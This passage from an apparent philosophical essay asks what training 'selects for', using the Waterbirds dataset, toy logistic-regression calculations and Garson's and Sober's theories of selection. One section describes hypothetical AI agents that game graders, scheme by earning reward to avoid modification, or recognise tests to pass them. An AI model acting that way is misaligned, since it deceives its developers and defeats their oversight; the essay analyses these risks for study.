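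Logistic regression shows how training can produce such a model. Suppose each feature has one weight, and all the features agree in 90% of the photographs, while only the background is wrong in 5% and only the light is wrong in the other 5%. A photograph with the wrong background lowers the background's weight but raises the light's, since its light is right. A photograph with the wrong light does the reverse, by the same amount. These changes cancel, and the remaining photographs raise both weights, so neither rival's weight ever falls, even though the designer has broken both correlations.

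If the weights start at zero and the step size is 1, after ten steps the bird's weight is about 1.37 and each rival's is about 1.07. A duck in a dim forest then scores 1.37 − 2.14 = −0.77, so the model classifies it as a landbird. The bird's weight takes roughly 275 steps to exceed the rivals' combined weight, after which the model classifies these ducks correctly. In the very long run the model uses only the bird, because the max-margin classifier does. A network that stopped training early, or that memorized the exceptions, might never reach that point.

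Photographs in which both rivals disagree with the bird would push both weights down. But the number of combinations doubles with each rival, reaching 1,024 with ten, and a rule can match the intended feature in every combination the designer tries and depart from it in one the designer doesn't. Following the majority is a natural result for a network that adds up evidence, whereas a rule that fails in only one of 1,024 combinations would be complicated, and training may be unlikely to find it. That is a reason to worry less about the most contrived rules, but it rests on our beliefs about networks rather than on the separating cases.

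### Rules about contexts and rules about labels

Some rival rules follow the intended feature only in certain contexts. Suppose that every separating case is an edited photograph, with the bird pasted onto a new background. A network could then learn to go by the bird when a photograph looks edited and by the background otherwise. This is plausible, since BERT could tell edited film reviews from original ones 77% of the time. The rule fits all the training data and passes any test on more edited photographs. It would fail only on an unedited photograph in which the bird and background conflict, such as one of a duck in a real forest. Models that behave well except under particular prompts, as some did after inoculation prompting, may have learned rules of this kind.

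Another rival is "give whatever answer gets labelled correct". No labelled example can count against this rule, not even a separating case, because it matches every label by definition. Mistaken labels even favour it over the intended feature. In the original Waterbirds data, the western meadowlark, a landbird, is labelled a waterbird, so a model that went by the true kind of bird would have a higher loss on meadowlarks than one that reproduced the labels. An image classifier that follows this rule only learns to call meadowlarks waterbirds, but a language model that can work out what a grader will like could learn to give whatever answer the grader will approve, which can be quite different from the answer the intended feature would give.

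We might object that this is a more general description of the same success rather than a rival. Goode and Griffiths make that point about the polar bear. They argue that being warm and being good for fitness don't compete because they belong to different levels of explanation, like being red and being coloured. Artiga replies that the comparison fails because a coat can be warm without helping its owner, whereas nothing can be red without being coloured. By that test, following the bird and following the label are distinct, because they differ in the case of the meadowlark.

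Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, concludes that what a frog's visual state represents when it snaps at a fly really is indeterminate, and that this is no more damaging than the vagueness of ordinary words. The frog detects small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to get food. Its evolutionary history supports describing the state as representing a small dark moving thing, a fly or food, and specialists don't agree on which description a good theory should deliver.

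A classifier has a similar chain. It responds to a flat bill in order to identify a duck, and it identifies a duck in order to give the right label. We can accept all three steps as descriptions of what lowered the loss, much as Bergman does for the frog. But the indeterminacy matters to a designer, because the three descriptions predict different answers for a duck with its bill hidden under a wing, or for a bird that labellers habitually mislabel.

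### Whether gradient descent is selection

Step 4 also assumes that training is a selection process, which is open to doubt. Natural selection needs a population of variants, some of which survive and reproduce better than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single network without making or discarding rival copies, and it calculates a direction of improvement instead of trying random changes. Defenders of the comparison reply that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take, but it never takes the other steps, so they compete only in a loose sense.

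Reproduction may not be necessary for selection. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait's function is the activity that led to its "differential reproduction" or its "differential retention" within a population. His main example is synapses, the connections between neurons, which don't have offspring but do outlast one another. If experimenters cover one of a newborn kitten's eyes, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Covering both eyes doesn't have this effect. So the covered eye's connections disappear because the open eye's busier connections displace them, not just because they are idle.

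Garson also counts trial-and-error learning, in which an animal tries several behaviours and repeats the one that brings a reward. This is close to reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Under Hebb's rule, neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. Garson excludes this process when it works alone, because it strengthens connections without competition between them.

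The population requirement is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness has a function in rocks. Garson first explained this by saying that the rocks don't affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then pointed to rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) responds that members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as animals do at a water hole. Rocks in a tumbler share no resource, so they don't form a population under this stricter definition. Some philosophers, including Roloff (2023) in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, reject the whole extension.

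If training meets Garson's definition, the members of the population must be dispositions inside one network, such as the responses to the bird and to the background. These dispositions do seem to share a resource, which is the error that remains to be corrected. In the two-weight model with fully matched photographs, the push on the bird's weight is 0.5 at the start. If the background's weight has already reached 3, that push is only 0.05, because the response to the background has removed most of the error that would have made the response to the bird grow.

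The fit is imperfect. In the two-weight model each disposition has its own weight, but in a large network the same neurons can contribute to both. It also isn't clear how many dispositions a large network has, or when two of them are of the same type. Gradient descent also needn't eliminate either disposition, since both weights can grow together, one faster than the other.

*What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) recounts Sober's argument that natural selection can't explain why an individual organism has the traits it does rather than different ones. Garson agrees. On this view, selection explains why most zebras have stripes, while inheritance and development explain why a particular zebra has them. With a classifier, we want to explain why this one network follows the background when it could have followed the bird. Selection among whole networks does occur when designers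 train fifty networks with different settings and keep the best. But it can't explain why this one follows the background, which is another reason to look inside the network.

Much of step 4 holds even if training isn't selection. Sober defines selection for a trait by what the trait causes, and training similarly strengthens a response to the extent that doing so would lower the loss. In one respect this is more discriminating than natural selection, which can act only on variants that already exist. We can therefore restate step 4 without the word "selection" as "following the bird grew stronger than following the background because it lowered the loss more".

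Calling training a selection process is useful in one way. On Garson's theory, a trait's function depends on its history, but its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A broken arm still has its function even when it can't move properly. Likewise, training might have strengthened a response because it tracked birds, but the finished network might still fail to track birds in fog, or after later fine-tuning alters the response. So step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, even when we have described the history correctly.

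### Motivations that training favours equally

The *behavioral selection model* applies this way of thinking to advanced AI agents. It measures the influence of a cognitive pattern, such as a motivation, by how much the agent's choices would change without it. A pattern gains influence by leading to actions that strengthen it, which in reinforcement learning are mostly actions that earn reward.

Take an agent that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Several quite different motivations would lead it to earn as much reward as possible:

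- It might want the reward itself, or something very close to it.
- It might want something in the distant future, and try to earn reward now because otherwise its developers would change it or never put it to use. The usual name for such an agent is a schemer.
- It might have a patchwork of narrower aims, such as passing tests in one context and sounding agreeable in another.

These motivations produce the same behaviour in training, so training favours them equally. The motivation the developers intended may do worse than all three. If a test is faulty, an agent that wants to write correct code fails it, while an agent that wants to pass tests gets the reward.

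The model therefore needs a second ingredient, which is how likely each motivation was to arise before training began to favour any of them. Simpler motivations may arise more easily, and so may those that need less reasoning to act on. There may be many more possible long-term goals than short-term ones. Earlier training on human text also makes some motivations more familiar than others. The two ingredients combine roughly as in probability theory:

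odds after training ≈ odds before training × how much better one motivation does in training.

If two motivations behave identically in training, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't move. If separating cases favour the intended motivation by 100 to 1, but a rival was 1,000 times as likely to begin with, the rival is still ahead by 10 to 1. The agent then probably doesn't have the intended motivation, even though, as in step 4, training favoured it over the rival. The formula is only an analogy, since training doesn't draw motivations at random from a list, and nobody has measured the odds.

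Critics can fairly say that this leaves the model with little power to predict. It defines motivation so broadly that some set of motivations fits any behaviour, so its predictions depend mostly on the starting odds, which are unmeasured. Its proponents also accept that the order of events could matter more than it does in the model. An agent caught early in a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward, and training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

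Developers' own testing complicates this further, because discarding agents that misbehave in tests selects against agents that would do anything for reward. A developer can offer such an agent a high reward for doing something harmful and see whether it accepts. A schemer would have a reason to decline, so the agents that remain might have good motivations, or they might be the best at recognizing tests.

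### Designers and breeders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably be disastrous, compare training with natural selection. They point out that evolution favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people use contraception, and they think we likewise shouldn't expect AI systems to want what training rewards. A common reply is that training is more like selective breeding. Breeders choose the animals' living conditions and the standard for which ones reproduce, just as designers choose the data and the loss. People bred dogs to behave well around humans, not to spread their genes in every possible environment, and most dogs do behave well around humans.

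The comparison with breeding captures the designer's control over what training rewards, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Breeders who selected foxes for tameness also got some with curly tails and floppy ears. And we have only seen how dogs behave in situations where they don't have great power over their owners. In other ways, the comparison understates what training can do. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight at each step. A language model can also represent a complicated idea such as "what my developers want", which a dog's genes presumably can't, though it may not act on that idea. Learning within a single brain may be a closer match for gradient descent, except that people can't choose what their own brains find rewarding.

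Breeding matters to Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini for a different reason: we can ask breeders what they were selecting for. Training also has a designer, so perhaps we could ask them the same question.

That would tell us what the designer wanted, but not what training selected for. Suppose one designer wants to sort photographs by bird and another wants to sort them by background, and both use the fully matched photographs. Their data are identical except for the names of the labels. If they start from the same weights and show the photographs in the same order, they get the same network. The designers' intentions affect training only through the data, the labels and the objective, which are the same here.

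Harnad similarly argues in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* that a breeder is just one more part of an animal's environment, removing some animals as a predator would. A letter in the London Review of Books argues that if Fodor's test works for artificial selection, it works for natural selection too. The matched photographs also suggest that artificial selection is no better than natural selection at separating the two features when the designer's intention makes no difference to which models do well.

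### Testing a process and changing it

Harnad also reports that Fodor extended his argument to learning. An animal that is rewarded for choosing a green triangle may be choosing green things, triangles or only green triangles, and the rewards don't show which. Harnad replies that we find out by running further experiments, as in any other science. Fodor could accept this and still insist that the experimenter, not the original training, draws the distinction.

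The strength of this point depends on how the experimenter uses the case that separates the two features. Offering a trained animal a red triangle once, without a reward, tests what it has already learned, while rewarding it for choosing red triangles teaches it something new. The same distinction applies between showing a finished network a duck in a forest and adding that image to its training data.

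Confusing these leads to a bad argument about the *original* training: a network trained on random backgrounds would have learned to follow the bird, so the original training selected for following the bird. Artiga identifies the same mistake in arguments about the frog. In Sober's method, we change one possible cause and ask whether the same outcome would still have occurred. In the argument about frogs, we imagine different flies and also a different visual system, evolved to suit them. What would have evolved then depends on irrelevant matters, such as how hard the other available prey would have been to catch. What a network would have learned from random backgrounds also depends on irrelevant matters, such as how easy the birds in those photographs are to recognize, so we can't infer from it which response lowered the loss on the matched photographs.

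There is a better way to ask about the original training, which is to separate the features in the model and leave the data alone. Sober mentions experiments in which biologists disable one of two correlated genes, then the other, then both, to find out which of them affects survival. A designer could do the same with a network's responses and measure the loss on the original photographs. Suppose that the bird adds 2 to the score for the right answer and the matching background adds 3:

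| Responses left working | Loss on the matched photographs |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.007 |
| Background only | 0.049 |
| Bird only | 0.127 |
| Neither | 0.693 |

Both responses lower the loss, but the response to the background lowers it more. The designer may need some separating cases to find the two responses, but the network never trains on them. Repeating the measurement on copies of the network saved during training would show when each response began to help. The method assumes that the designer can switch off one response without disturbing the other, which is difficult in a large network.

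This answers part of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's objection. There is a fact about which responses lowered the loss in the original training, just as there is a fact about whether pumping kept animals alive, and neither fact depends on anyone's intentions. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also demand a mechanism that connects a trait's causing success with selection for that trait. Sober answers that these are the same thing, so no mechanism is needed to connect them.

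They are right, however, that a process can't favour one of two features on the basis of a difference that never shows up in its results. When every bird is photographed against its usual background, a model can reach the same loss by using either the bird or the background. To make the loss favour the bird, somebody had to notice that birds can appear against other backgrounds and decide how to label those photographs. A follower of Fodor could say that the selection therefore still depends on a mind, as it does in breeding.

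The best reply is that exceptions can arise without a mind to produce them. A storm can blow pale mice onto dark soil, and owls will then treat them differently from dark mice without anybody planning it. Similarly, a photographer may happen to photograph a duck in a forest. In training a classifier, a mind contributes the label, which counts that duck as a waterbird despite the background. Natural selection works without labels because a mouse either survives or doesn't. So training can't do without the designer's judgement, which sets the standard of success, but once the labels are in place, an ordinary calculation does the selecting.

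Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's doubts about laws of selection also arise for training. For the two-weight model, we can calculate which response will grow faster for any proportion of exceptions, including untried ones. That is a generalization about selection for a feature, and it supports counterfactuals. Nobody has a comparable formula for large networks, because the outcome depends on the architecture, the earlier training and the step size. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini took such dependence on context as a sign that there are no laws to find. Sober points out that the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of every other body, and that this only means the law has many variables. Designers don't yet know most of the variables they would need to predict what a large network will learn from a new set of separating cases.
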